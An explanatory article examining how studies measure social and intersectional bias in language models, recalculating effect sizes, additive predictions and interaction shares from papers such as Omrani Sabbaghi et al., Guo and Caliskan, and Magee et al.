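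GPT-Neo had a d of at least 0.5 on six of the twelve comparisons, more than any other model, and the researchers connect this with earlier evidence that larger and better models are more biased. But three of the six are the comparisons for intelligence, education and social class, where a good valence measure should show a difference. GPT-Neo's scores may be higher partly because the test works better on it. The five models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

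### Changing the word order

In all 4,096 sentences, the word for age comes first and the word for sex comes directly before "person". Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues chose this order to sound fairly natural ("thin female person" is more common than "female thin person"), and they list the fixed order as a limitation. The words nearest to "person", or those at the start, might contribute most to its score. Nearness alone can't explain the results, since GPT-Neo's d was 0.10 for sex and 0.50 for age, but a fixed order can't separate the effect of a word from that of its position. Testing every order of the twelve attributes would have taken about two trillion sentences, far beyond their computing capacity.

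They also acknowledge that the sentences are unnatural, because most descriptions of people mention only one or two characteristics. A model will rarely if ever have seen twelve in a row during training, and it may not process such a list as it would an ordinary sentence. They suggest swapping words in sentences that people have written.

A smaller experiment dealt with word order and, to some extent, with length. It used only GPT-Neo and five attributes: race, sex, religion, gender and sexual orientation. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the words and 5! = 120 ways to arrange them, which gives 3,840 sentences. The researchers ranked these by the projection of "person" and counted how often each word appeared in the most and least pleasant tenths. Each word is in half of all the sentences, so a word with no effect should be in about 50% of each tenth:

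| Word | Most pleasant tenth | Least pleasant tenth |
|---|---|---|
| heterosexual | 93.8% | 0.3% |
| cisgender | 70.1% | 6.8% |
| Christian | 65.1% | 49.2% |
| black | 63.5% | 45.1% |
| female | 52.9% | 48.4% |
| male | 47.1% | 51.6% |
| white | 36.5% | 54.9% |
| Muslim | 34.9% | 50.8% |
| transgender | 29.9% | 93.2% |
| homosexual | 6.3% | 99.7% |

The table counts each word separately, but its counts show that most sentences in the least pleasant tenth contain both "homosexual" and "transgender". Of those 384 sentences, only one lacks "homosexual" and 26 lack "transgender", so at least 357, or 93%, contain both, compared with a quarter of the full set. This could happen if the two words had separate effects that added up, so it isn't yet evidence of an interaction.

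Percentages taken from only the highest or lowest scores can make a difference between groups look more absolute than it is. Suppose two equally large groups of sentences have scores that follow bell curves, with averages one standard deviation apart. About 87% of the lowest tenth of scores would come from the lower-scoring group. Yet in random pairs with one sentence from each group, the sentence from the lower-scoring group would have the higher score about a quarter of the time. The 99.7% for "homosexual" still indicates a strong effect, but it doesn't mean that 99.7% of the sentences with that word had low scores.

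Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues describe the two experiments as mostly consistent. That's fair for sexual orientation and for race, where both slightly favour "black". It's less true of the others. Gender identity had a fairly small effect on GPT-Neo in the twelve-attribute sentences (d = 0.24), but "transgender" is in nearly all of the least pleasant five-attribute ones. The results for religion seem to change direction. "Muslim" had the higher average in the longer sentences, but "Christian" is almost twice as common among the most pleasant of the shorter ones. An average and a count of extreme cases are different statistics, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do suggest that GPT-Neo's apparent bias for or against a religion depends on which other words are in the sentence, or on their order. The experiments changed both at once, so they can't separate the two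 effects.

### Why the tiny p-values add little

The twelve-attribute test produced 60 comparisons across the five models. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ in 28 of them and above the usual threshold of 0.05 in only eight. The p-values are this low mostly because the design contains so many sentences, so they are not overwhelming evidence of bias.

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of observations. With 4,096 sentences, a d of about 0.06 reaches the threshold, even though it accounts for only about a tenth of 1% of the variation in the scores. The researcher also chooses the number of sentences. Adding a thirteenth pair of words that has no effect, perhaps "left-handed" and "right-handed", would double the number of sentences and make nearly all the p-values smaller, without changing the values of d or providing any new information about the model.

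Ecologists have had the same problem with computer simulations. White, Rassweiler and colleagues point out in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that a researcher can get any p-value they like by running a simulation enough times. They describe a model of rocky reefs in which a change to how lobsters hunt had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ after about 24,000 runs, although the modellers concluded that the change had little effect on the reef.

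White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference, is known to be false from the start. Two simulations programmed differently will produce different results, so the only question is how large the difference is. Similarly, "cisgender" and "transgender" have different embeddings in a language model, so their average effects on "person" over 2,048 sentences are almost certainly not exactly equal.

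There is a more basic problem, which is that the test involves no sampling. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, explain that a p-value deals only with random error, such as the error from surveying some of a city's residents instead of all of them. For a simple random sample, the standard error of an average is:

standard error = √[(1 − n/N) × s²/n]

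Here n is the sample size, N is the population size and s² is the sample variance. When the sample is the whole population, n = N, so the first factor and the standard error are both zero. Omrani Sabbaghi's team scored all 4,096 sentences that the template allows. If those sentences are the population, the differences between their averages are exact, and there is no sampling uncertainty for a p-value to account for.

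The 4,096 sentences aren't a random sample of all the ways of describing a person, even if they are meant to represent them. They share one template, one word order and one pair of words per attribute, so they contain little information about what would happen with "gay" instead of "homosexual", or "poor" instead of "destitute".

Psychologists call a related mistake pseudoreplication: counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) compares a language model that answers 40 prompts in one session to one person who reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but not 40 participants. Lin recommends planning a study around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions or separate models. For a conclusion about language models in general, each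 model would count as one unit, so there are only five here. Lin suggests that one common method for such data needs about 20 models to give stable estimates.

The sizes of the differences are still useful. White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then reporting the actual size. It would also help to know in how many of the 2,048 matched pairs the score moved in the same direction, and whether the result holds when the template or synonyms change. Five separately trained models agree on sexual orientation, which is more persuasive than any of the p-values.

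### Repeating the test on instruction-tuned models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same twelve pairs of words on Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in versions with seven to eight billion parameters. They used a method they called ReBias-Lens to study what happens inside a model when someone asks it to reconsider a biased answer.

Their prompt therefore has two turns. The model first answers a multiple-choice question that has a neutral option, then reconsiders its answer in the second turn. One version of the follow-up asks the model to make sure its answer is unbiased and doesn't rely on stereotypes, and another asks it to remove bias and answer again. A third version has neither instruction. The researchers compared the valence projections before and after the second turn, using two measures of "valence fluctuation", or VF.

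Global-VF is the variance of the projections over all the sentences:

Global-VF = mean of (S − mean of S)²

If every description of a person had the same projection, Global-VF would be zero. The reduction after reconsidering is a percentage of the original value:

reduction = (Global-VF before − Global-VF after) ÷ Global-VF before × 100%

Local-VF deals with one attribute at a time and works like d:

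Local-VF = (mean projection with the first word − mean projection with the second word) ÷ standard deviation of the projections

Global-VF fell in all four models, with average reductions ranging from 73% in Mistral to 88% in Llama 3.1. Variance is in squared units, so the spread of the projection scores is its square root and fell by a smaller percentage. After a 73% reduction, 27% of the variance remains, and √0.27 ≈ 0.52, so the typical spread has roughly halved. An 88% reduction leaves about 35% of the original spread.

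It's also unclear how much of the drop came from asking for less bias. Averaged over the models, the reductions were 89% and 84% with the two instructions and 69% without either, so most of the drop happened even when nobody had mentioned bias. In these left-to-right models, a later request can't change an earlier embedding, so the score after reconsidering has to come from a later point in the conversation. More text that is the same in every version then separates it from the group words, which could by itself shrink the differences and explain part of the drop.

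A lower variance doesn't necessarily mean a fairer representation. Global-VF includes the difference between "smart" and "stupid" as well as the one between "white" and "black", so a model whose representations didn't reflect the description would have a very low Global-VF.

The researchers also looked for the layers responsible. The projections before and after reconsidering began to diverge in the middle-to-deep layers. To test whether any single layer was essential, they zeroed the weights of one layer at a time, covering the layer where the lasting drop in variance began and the three layers on either side. The reduction mostly remained, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any one of those layers. Disabling a layer before or at the transition generally had more effect than disabling one after it.

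### When a smaller gap counts as more bias

The results for single attributes were much less uniform. After the model reconsidered, the absolute size of Local-VF fell in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 but only 53% for Llama 3.1, and in every model it clearly grew for some attributes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that asking a model to reconsider reduces bias overall but can lock in or amplify particular biases.

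Some of that growth may come from the formula. Local-VF divides by the spread of the scores, and the spread is what shrank. Take an invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two words | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Local-VF | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The gap between the groups has fallen by 30%, while Local-VF has risen by 40%. The groups are closer together, but group membership now accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Whether this counts as more bias depends on whether the question is about the size of the gap or about that share.

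Llama 3.1 fits this explanation. It had the largest average reduction in Global-VF and the smallest share of cases where Local-VF fell. If its spread shrank to 35% of the original, the gap for an attribute would have to shrink by more than 65% for Local-VF to fall. A gap that shrank by 60% would count as amplified bias. Reporting the raw gaps next to Local-VF would show how many of the Local-VF increases occurred while the gap shrank.

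The models' answers are simple counts, so they don't have this problem. After reconsidering, Qwen2.5 moved 90% of its answers from biased options to neutral ones. Llama 3.1 was more sensitive to wording. It refused questions about intelligence after one of the two instructions and answered them directly after the other, although the instructions mean much the same thing.

The clearest example of unequal correction comes from Llama 3 8B. Among cases where the model had first chosen a particular non-neutral option, 86.5% moved to the neutral option after it reconsidered when the description included "heterosexual", but only 48.1% did when it included "homosexual". The request to reconsider therefore introduced a new difference for this attribute, where the model's first answers had been fairly even (the counts for the two words differed by 81). The request worked well for both "tall" and "short",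 even though their initial counts had differed by 247.

This is stronger evidence of amplified bias than an increase in Local-VF, since dividing by a smaller spread can't explain it. But it comes from only one model answering multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues note that their findings may not carry over to longer, open-ended answers. Although every sentence contained twelve attributes, they examined only one at a time and leave combinations to future work.

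## Telling an intersectional effect from a sum of separate effects

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues put twelve attributes into every sentence, but each of their effect sizes describes only one attribute. We can't work out how a model represents Black women from d for race and d for sex alone, because the two effects could add up or could change each other. Social theorists make a similar distinction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) contrasts an additive model of intersectionality, in which disadvantages accumulate across a person's identities, with an interactive model, in which they combine into something beyond their sum. It places most AI research closer to the additive model.

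### The difference of differences

Suppose a model scores job applications out of 100 and gives these average scores:

| | male | female | female − male |
|---|---|---|---|
| **white** | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| **black** | 74 | 62 | −12 |

Changing "male" to "female" costs white applicants 4 points and Black applicants 12. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

interaction = (black female − black male) − (white female − white male) = −12 − (−4) = −8

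Starting with race gives the same answer, since the racial gap is −14 among women and −6 among men, and −14 − (−6) = −8. Saying that the gender penalty is larger for Black applicants is therefore equivalent to saying that the race penalty is larger for women.

If the effects only added up, Black women would score 74 + 76 − 80 = 70. Their actual average is 62, 8 points lower. Some researchers instead calculate the baseline by starting from the overall average of 73 and adding half of each main effect. The main effects here are −10 for race and −8 for gender, so this baseline is 73 − 5 − 4 = 64, 2 points above the actual average. In a two-by-two table, the gap from the first baseline is always four times the gap from the second. Both baselines are valid, but a reported "departure from additivity" means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used.

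*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference of differences to study how models adapt to signs of a user's identity. It found five significant interactions in a Llama model, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4. All six in Qwen3-14B involved race and age, specifically adolescents. The paper calls the effect "real but sparse and model-specific", which suggests that it isn't safe to assume either that biases always compound or that they just add up.

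An interaction doesn't have to hurt the group with two disadvantages most. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied the identities of people in joking exchanges. In Claude, the race effect was 18.0 percentage points for men and 11.3 for women, an interaction of 6.7 points. GPT-4o's results were close to additive.

### Why the scale matters

Whether two effects add up can depend on how the researcher expresses them. Suppose a screening model recommends these shares of applicants:

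| | male | female | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **white** | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 0.75 |
| **black** | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 0.50 |

There is no interaction in percentage points, because the rate for women is 10 points lower than the rate for men in both rows. There is an interaction in ratios, because white women's chances are three quarters of white men's, while Black women's are half of Black men's. If the model instead recommended 15% of Black women, the ratios would match at 0.75, but the differences would be 10 and 5 points. From the same data, a researcher using ratios could then report no interaction, while one using differences could report a smaller penalty for Black women.

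Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The rejection rates in the table are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. White women's rejection rate is 1.17 times white men's, and Black women's is 1.13 times Black men's. By this measure the gender penalty is slightly larger for white women, although the model's decisions are the same. Percentage points don't have this problem, since a 10-point fall in recommendations is a 10-point rise in rejections.

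Measuring effects in percentage points also causes problems near 0% and 100%, where the additive prediction can be impossible. If the model recommended 30% of white men, 12% of white women and 15% of Black men, the additive prediction for Black women would be −3%. The actual rate can't be below 0%, so there would be an interaction of at least 3 points, which would look like leniency towards Black women.

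Some interactions exist on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. In the earlier example where the averages for each race and gender were all 55%, being female helps white applicants and hurts Black ones, and no such scale can make those two effects equal. When both effects have the same direction and differ only in size, the researcher has to choose a scale, preferably before seeing the results, and state it. Percentage points are the natural choice for counting how many people a decision affects. The choice is less clear for valence projections, since nobody has shown that equal steps along a valence direction correspond to equal differences in pleasantness.

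### Scoring worst is not the same as losing more than the sum

People often run together three claims about a group with two disadvantages:

- It has the worst score.
- Its penalty is larger than the two separate penalties added together.
- It has traits attached to it that neither of the broader groups has.

The first two can come apart in both directions, as these invented scores show (higher is better):

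| White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Additive prediction | Black women worst? | Extra penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 74 | 70 | 70 | yes | no |
| 80 | 76 | 74 | 62 | 70 | yes | yes |
| 80 | 90 | 70 | 75 | 80 | no | yes |

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) criticises a common test that counts a result as intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. The test would count the top row, even though the combined effect there is only the sum of the separate effects. It would miss the bottom row, where Black women score higher than Black men but 5 points below the additive prediction.

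The paper's replacement measure compares a subgroup's average answers with an additive prediction. The paper applies it to fourteen models that answered the same questionnaire. Because the answers form a profile rather than a single score, the measure is the distance between the actual and predicted profiles. A distance can't be negative, so random variation in the answers will make it positive even without an interaction. The distance also doesn't show whether the subgroup fared better or worse than predicted, so that has to be checked in the answers themselves.

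An additive penalty can still be serious, because the interaction measures how the separate effects combine, not the size of the total harm. In the screening example, the model recommends 10% of Black women and 40% of white men, even though the interaction is zero in percentage points.

The claim about distinct traits needs different evidence, because a stereotype can be specific to a group without affecting the group's overall score. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, give the example of hair weaves, which people associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. Researchers call such associations emergent.

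### What the twelve-attribute results leave over

The d values from the twelve-attribute test are main effects, because each one averages over every combination of the other eleven words. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that they evaluate bias for "individual or two differential categories" and that the method would extend easily to combinations.

They also expect the biases to intensify one another, partly because people describe women by their appearance more often than they do men, so penalties for words such as "fat" would affect women more. That may well be true of ordinary text, but it isn't evidence of an interaction. Even if every penalty were the same size for both sexes, women's average would be lower because they would incur more penalties.

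A researcher could use the 4,096 sentences to check for an interaction between race and sex by averaging the projections in each of the four groups of 1,024 sentences and taking the difference of differences. The paper doesn't give those averages, but its d values show how much of the variation could come from interactions of any kind.

The starting point is the d²/4 rule from the previous section. To see where it comes from, let D be the difference between an attribute's two averages and σ the standard deviation of all the scores, so that d = D ÷ σ. Half of the sentences have an average D/2 above the overall mean, and the other half D/2 below it. The variance due to the attribute is therefore (D/2)², and its share of the total is:

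(D² ÷ 4) ÷ σ² = d² ÷ 4

Each word appears equally often with every word from the other pairs, so the attributes' shares don't overlap and can be added:

share due to all main effects = (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₂²) ÷ 4

With no random noise in the scores, the remainder consists entirely of interactions. The percentages below are a new calculation from the published d values and don't appear in the paper:

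| Model | Twelve main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 87% | 13% |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 13% |
| ALBERT | 82% | 18% |
| XLNet | 48% | 52% |
| T5 | 39% | 61% |

For XLNet and T5, twelve separate biases account for less than half of what was measured. The remainder covers all 66 pairs, 220 triples and thousands of larger combinations of the twelve attributes, so it doesn't mean that these two models are especially biased against people with several disadvantages. Some of the combinations may have nothing to do with social groups. For example, the template produces contradictions such as "educated illiterate", which a model might represent oddly.

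The 87% for GPT-Neo also doesn't rule out a large interaction between two particular attributes. A difference of differences of I standard deviations accounts for I²/16 of the variance. If the interaction between race and sex accounted for all of the remaining 13%, I would be 4 × √0.13, or about 1.44. GPT-Neo's average difference for sex is 0.10 in favour of "male", so the difference could then be 0.82 in favour of "male" for one race and 0.62 in favour of "female" for the other. One pair is very unlikely to account for the whole 13%, but the published table doesn't rule that out.

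The value of d also depends on which other attributes are in the sentence. Leaving out social class would change the denominator of every other d, as the previous calculations for GPT-Neo showed, and it can also change the numerator when attributes interact. Suppose "female" raises the projection of "person" by 1 after "young" and lowers it by 1 after "old". A test that uses both words would find no average effect of sex, but a test that uses only "young" would find a difference of 1. T5's d of −0.93 for sex might therefore be quite different in a shorter sentence.

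### Comparing Black women with white men

Other researchers have tested combined groups directly, usually with first names. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) ran association tests on seven models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured how much more closely pleasant words were associated with white men's names than with the names of Black men, white women and Black women. They repeated this with embeddings of the name alone, of a whole sentence containing it, and of the name within that sentence.

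Their main finding is that, where the comparison with Black women was statistically significant, its d was larger than those for Black men and white women in all but one case. This is evidence that Black women score worst, but it's weaker than it sounds, because looking only at significant results favours cases where d for Black women happens to be large. Across all 20 comparisons in the published table, d is largest for Black women in only ten. In the static embeddings of names, for example, d was 1.06 for Black men and 0.48 for Black women.

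The results can't show whether the penalty for Black women exceeds the sum of the penalties for Black men and white women. For names alone in the smaller GPT-2, d was 1.43 for Black men, 1.06 for white women and 1.64 for Black women. The first two add up to 2.49, but d can't exceed 2 in these tests, so Black women's d could never have reached the sum. Each d also has its own denominator, so adding them would be meaningless even without that limit. The raw association scores would allow a proper comparison. Tan and Celis describe their study as a preliminary look at how the identities interact.

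Names may also be a poor way to represent Black women in some models. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, compared the pattern of similarities among embeddings with idealised patterns in which words like "woman" belong with one group of names and not another. In BERT, the female words fitted better with Black men's names (a correlation of 0.323) than with Black women's (0.116). Among white names, they fitted better with women's (0.373) than with men's (0.020). If BERT barely represents Black women's names as female, we can learn little about Black women from a test that uses those names.

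Lepori's main result concerns how models represent the groups. In static embeddings, the female words fitted white women's names much better than Black women's (0.669 against 0.091), and words for Black identity fitted Black men's names better than Black women's (0.298 against 0.174). BERT showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps, for phrases such as "Black woman". These results don't measure a penalty, but they affect how one should build an additive prediction, because a phrase like "a female person" may already lean towards white women. Building the prediction from the scores of white women, Black men and white men avoids such phrases.

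### Pooling thousands of contexts

A word's embedding changes with its sentence, so a test with one template gives only one of many possible values of d. Guo and Caliskan so collected sentences from Reddit comments written in 2014. They picked one embedding at random for each word in a test, calculated d, and repeated this 10,000 times. They couldn't try every combination, because even two contexts for each of 20 words would give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

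They combined the results with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool separate trials. It assumes that the true effect varies between contexts. The pooled effect is a weighted average:

pooled d = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 ÷ (Vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the variance within that sample and τ² is the estimated variance between samples. Noisier samples get less weight, but when τ² is large, the weights become nearly equal, so no single context dominates.

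Pooling shows a model's typical behaviour better than one template does, but it doesn't fix the problem with p-values. Five results were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000, even though every pooled d changed by less than 0.1. One GPT-2 result was significant at a d of 0.02.

Guo and Caliskan concluded that intersectional biases were the strongest of those they tested. The table shows the largest pooled d among their tests of each kind, using random contexts:

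| Model | Race | Gender | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.49 | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GPT | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The conclusion holds clearly only for ELMo. In BERT and GPT, a gender test had a higher value than any of the four intersectional tests.

A deeper problem with comparing the columns is that the tests use different attribute words. The race tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, while the intersectional tests contrast stereotypes that people had listed for African American or Mexican American women with stereotypes of white men. Words chosen to fit a group so closely could easily produce a larger d without any interaction. The groups in the intersectional tests also differ in both race and gender, so these tests can't separate the two. The results do support the claim that some models, particularly ELMo and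 BERT, associate these women's names with stereotypes about their group.

A fairer comparison would use the same attribute words for every group. Guo and Caliskan ran supplementary tests of this kind on all 15 pairs of six groups, with pleasantness as one of four sets of attributes. These come closer to testing for an extra penalty, though each d would still have its own denominator.

### Looking for traits that neither broader group has

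Guo and Caliskan also tried to find emergent traits automatically, using static embeddings. For African American women, the method works roughly like this:

1. Take a candidate word and measure how much closer it is to African American women's names than to those of another group, such as African American men.
2. Keep the word if the score is above a threshold for at least one comparison group.
3. Remove it if it also scores above the threshold for women compared with men, or for African Americans compared with European Americans.

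The words that remain count as emergent. Guo and Caliskan tested the method on 98 words and checked the results against a 2013 study by Ghavami and Peplau, in which people listed stereotypes of various groups. "Confident" and "unfeminine" were among the nine emergent words for African American women, and "feisty" was one of six for Mexican American women.

The reported accuracy is 84.7% for African American women and 65.3% for Mexican American women. A method that never identified any word as emergent would score higher, at 90.8% and 93.9%, because accuracy also counts words correctly left out, and 89 and 92 of the 98 words are not emergent. This is a better comparison than the reported rates for random identification, 9.2% and 6.1%, which are just the shares of emergent words in the list (9 and 6 out of 98).

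Accuracy is a poor measure when so few words are emergent, and a useful method could score below those figures. For Mexican American women, though, the method got 34 words wrong. At most six could be emergent words it missed, so it wrongly labelled at least 28 words as emergent. The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same 98 words, which would make the results look better than they would on new words.

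Even a word that passes all three steps may not be emergent in a strong sense. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a word scores 0.4 for women, 0.4 for African Americans and 0.8 for African American women. The method would label the word emergent, but 0.8 is the sum of the two separate associations.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, ran into a similar difficulty with RoBERTa. They scored how strongly the model associated traits with pairs of identities, such as "Democrat teenagers", and subtracted the higher of the two separate scores:

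emergence = score for the pair − the higher of its two separate scores

Two positive associations that add up would count as emergent here too. Some of the results also look like artefacts. Almost every nationality became more "trustworthy" when combined with "mechanic", because "mechanic" alone scored very low and adding any nationality raised the score to about average.

Cao and colleagues compared the emergent traits their method identified for race and gender with the findings of Ghavami and Peplau's human study. Of the traits the method identified, 83% matched the study, and the method found 65% of the study's traits. Guessing would have given 72% and 50%, so the method did somewhat better than chance. The trait scores for a pair had an average correlation of 0.56 with those of whichever single identity it most resembled, so the model's scores for a pair were often much like its scores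 for one of the pair's parts.

### Why a map of four groups can still be additive

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, plotted 100 personality traits on two axes. A trait's horizontal position is its average cosine similarity to words for men minus its average similarity to words for women. Its vertical position is the same calculation with words for white people and Black people. The four quadrants represent white men, white women, Black men and Black women.

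In static embeddings trained on web text, 59% of the traits fell in the white men's quarter and only 5% in the Black women's. The researchers describe this as the dominance of powerful groups and the near-invisibility of others. The imbalance follows almost entirely from the separate gender and race imbalances, since 65% of all the traits leaned towards men and 89% towards white people. If the two leanings were unrelated, we would expect 58% of the traits (0.65 × 0.89) in the white men's quarter and 4% (0.35 × 0.11) in the Black women's.

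The method couldn't have found emergent traits. A trait's position for race doesn't depend on gender, so a word that people associate only with Black women isn't given a distinct position on the map. Charlesworth and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave emergent traits to future work. They also applied the method to BERT with full phrases such as "a rich Black woman", but averaged over the other attributes before placing each trait, which removes any interaction.

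The results only partly support the claim that the doubly disadvantaged group fares worst. After the researchers rescaled the map to spread the traits more evenly, 48% of Black women's traits were positive, compared with 43% for Black men. For gender and class, poor women did have the lowest share, at 18%, compared with 28% for poor men. Black women's 5% share of the traits also depends on the training text. It was 21% and 23% in two sets of embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

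### How quickly the number of tests grows

The number of combinations to check grows quickly. Twelve attributes of two words each give 24 single words, 264 combinations of two words and 1,760 combinations of three. Real identvity attributes have more than two values, so the actual numbers are even larger. For embeddings, more combinations mostly mean more computing time. For generated text, each combination needs its own sample, and the samples can become very small.

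Detecting an interaction usually takes more data than detecting a main effect. If each of the four groups has n independent scores with standard deviation s, the standard error of a main effect is s ÷ √n, and the standard error of the interaction (the difference of differences) is 2s ÷ √n. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as much data. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as much. A study with enough data to find a race effect may have little chance of finding an interaction, so a non-significant interaction doesn't show that the effects are additive.

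Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a researcher who tests all 66 pairs of attributes would expect about three significant interactions even if no real ones existed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or 97%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 66 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real interactions harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 ÷ 66, and accepts that result and all those before it. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results on average, which suits a first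 search for interactions worth studying.

Some published interactions wouldn't remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a study of résumé scoring, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), two versions of Gemini showed race-by-gender interactions with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. The study covered 13 assistant versions, and a Bonferroni correction for one test per version would lower the threshold to 0.0038. The paper labels these analyses exploratory. Tan and Celis ran 92 tests on most of their models with a threshold of 0.01, so they could expect about one false positive per model. They found around 200 significant results in total, far more than chance would produce, though chance might explain a few of them.

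A complete set of template sentences has no sampling error, so a corrected p-value is no more meaningful than an uncorrected one. Searching many combinations can still mislead, because the largest of 66 interactions may reflect only a quirk of the template or word choice. One remedy is to search with one set of templates and synonyms, then measure the few largest interactions again with a different set. Interactions caused by such quirks should mostly shrink or disappear.

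## Fixed prompts scored on the text and answers a model gives

Most of the tests so far need a model's embeddings. A researcher without access to them can still send a model the same prompt with different group terms and score the text or answer it returns.

### Completing a sentence about "a deaf Hindu woman"

Magee and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021 on four versions of GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. These models were not trained to follow instructions or decline requests, so they just continued the prompt.

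The 280 openings combined four gender terms ("man", "woman", "transgender person" and "person") with seven options for religion and ten for disability, counting a blank in each of the last two sets. The researchers generated 100 sentences per opening from each model, 224,000 in total, and a classifier scored each sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

The overall average was 0.28. "Man" had the lowest average of the gender terms (0.22) and "person" the highest (0.32). Among the religions, "Muslim" was lowest (0.21) and "Buddhist" highest (0.37). "Disabled" averaged 0.22, compared with 0.31 for openings that didn't mention a disability.

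The researchers also checked whether the score for a combination follows from the scores for its terms. In 19 cases, an opening with three terms scored significantly lower than the average for each of its terms. They report this as 8.8% of 252 openings, but 19 is 8.8% of 216, the number of openings that mention both a religion and a disability (4 × 6 × 9).

They describe a "multiplying effect" of combining categories, but separate effects that add up could produce the same pattern. With three terms, the additive prediction is:

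prediction = gender average + disability average + religion average − 2 × overall average

For "a deaf Muslim man", this gives 0.22 + 0.25 + 0.21 − 0.56 = 0.12, and the actual score was 0.11. The table shows six of the 19 openings. The predictions are new calculations from the published averages, and rounding could change the difference between each predicted and actual score by up to 0.03.

| Opening | Additive prediction | Actual score |
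|---|---|---|
| A disabled Muslim man | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A deaf Muslim man | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| A disabled Muslim woman | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| A deaf Hindu man | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| A deaf Hindu woman | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A blind Hindu woman | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Across all 19 openings, the actual scores averaged only about 0.02 below the predictions. Some shortfall is expected, because these openings were listed for their low scores. So most of the 19 are poor evidence of an interaction, even though these groups got the most negative text.

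The openings in the last two rows, "A deaf Hindu woman" and "a blind Hindu woman", were the only ones that also scored significantly below every pair of their terms. The second is further below its prediction than any other opening on the list. Both would be good candidates for a new test with different wording.

### Sentiment about a person and sentiment towards them

A text can get a low sentiment score without being hostile to the person in it. One of the published sample sentences describes a deaf Muslim person suing a city for failing to intervene when someone attacked them. In another, a blind Christian woman loses a court case. A third calls a Christian wheelchair user "one more person who can not work and suffer". A sentiment classifier might well score all three as negative, but only the third demeans the person, and the first arguably takes the person's side.

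The same ambiguity affects "A blind Muslim man", the lowest-scoring opening that the researchers examined for common themes. Frequent words in its completions included "killed", "attacked", "police", "arrested" and "mosque", and none of the listed words concerned blindness. The models evidently associated Muslims with violence, which is a stereotype whether the man in the story is the attacker or the victim. The two kinds of story would affect a reader differently, but the score does not distinguish them. For "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia", the words were mostly medical, such as "hospital" and "cancer", which also lower the sentiment score without expressing dislike.

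The classifier pushed scores towards 0 or 1, so it could rate a neutral sentence as very negative. Longer sentences also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.23), so a group term could score lower just because it led to longer sentences.

The genre a prompt suggests also affects the scores. An opening such as "A blind Christian woman" sounds like a news report, and news reports are often about crimes and accidents. When Magee and colleagues put "Once upon a time" in front of the openings for the smallest GPT-2 model, its average score rose from 0.26 to 0.41, and "man" went from the lowest-scoring gender term to the highest. "Muslim" was still the lowest-scoring religion. The original low score for "man" therefore seems to come mostly from the association with news writing, which less easily explains the low score for "Muslim".

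### Questions with an "unknown" option

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this ambiguity because the researcher knows what each answer implies about the person. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for QA, or question answering), a set of 58,492 such questions, each based on a documented stereotype. Later researchers have used and adapted it widely.

In one example, the narrator is sitting under a tree when a Black man comes up, followed by a white woman. The question is "Who was trying to buy drugs?", and the options are the Black man, the white woman and "not known". The context is ambiguous, so the correct answer is "not known". The disambiguated version adds a sentence identifying which of the two wanted drugs. Across the disambiguated questions, the correct answer fits the stereotype half the time and contradicts it the other half.

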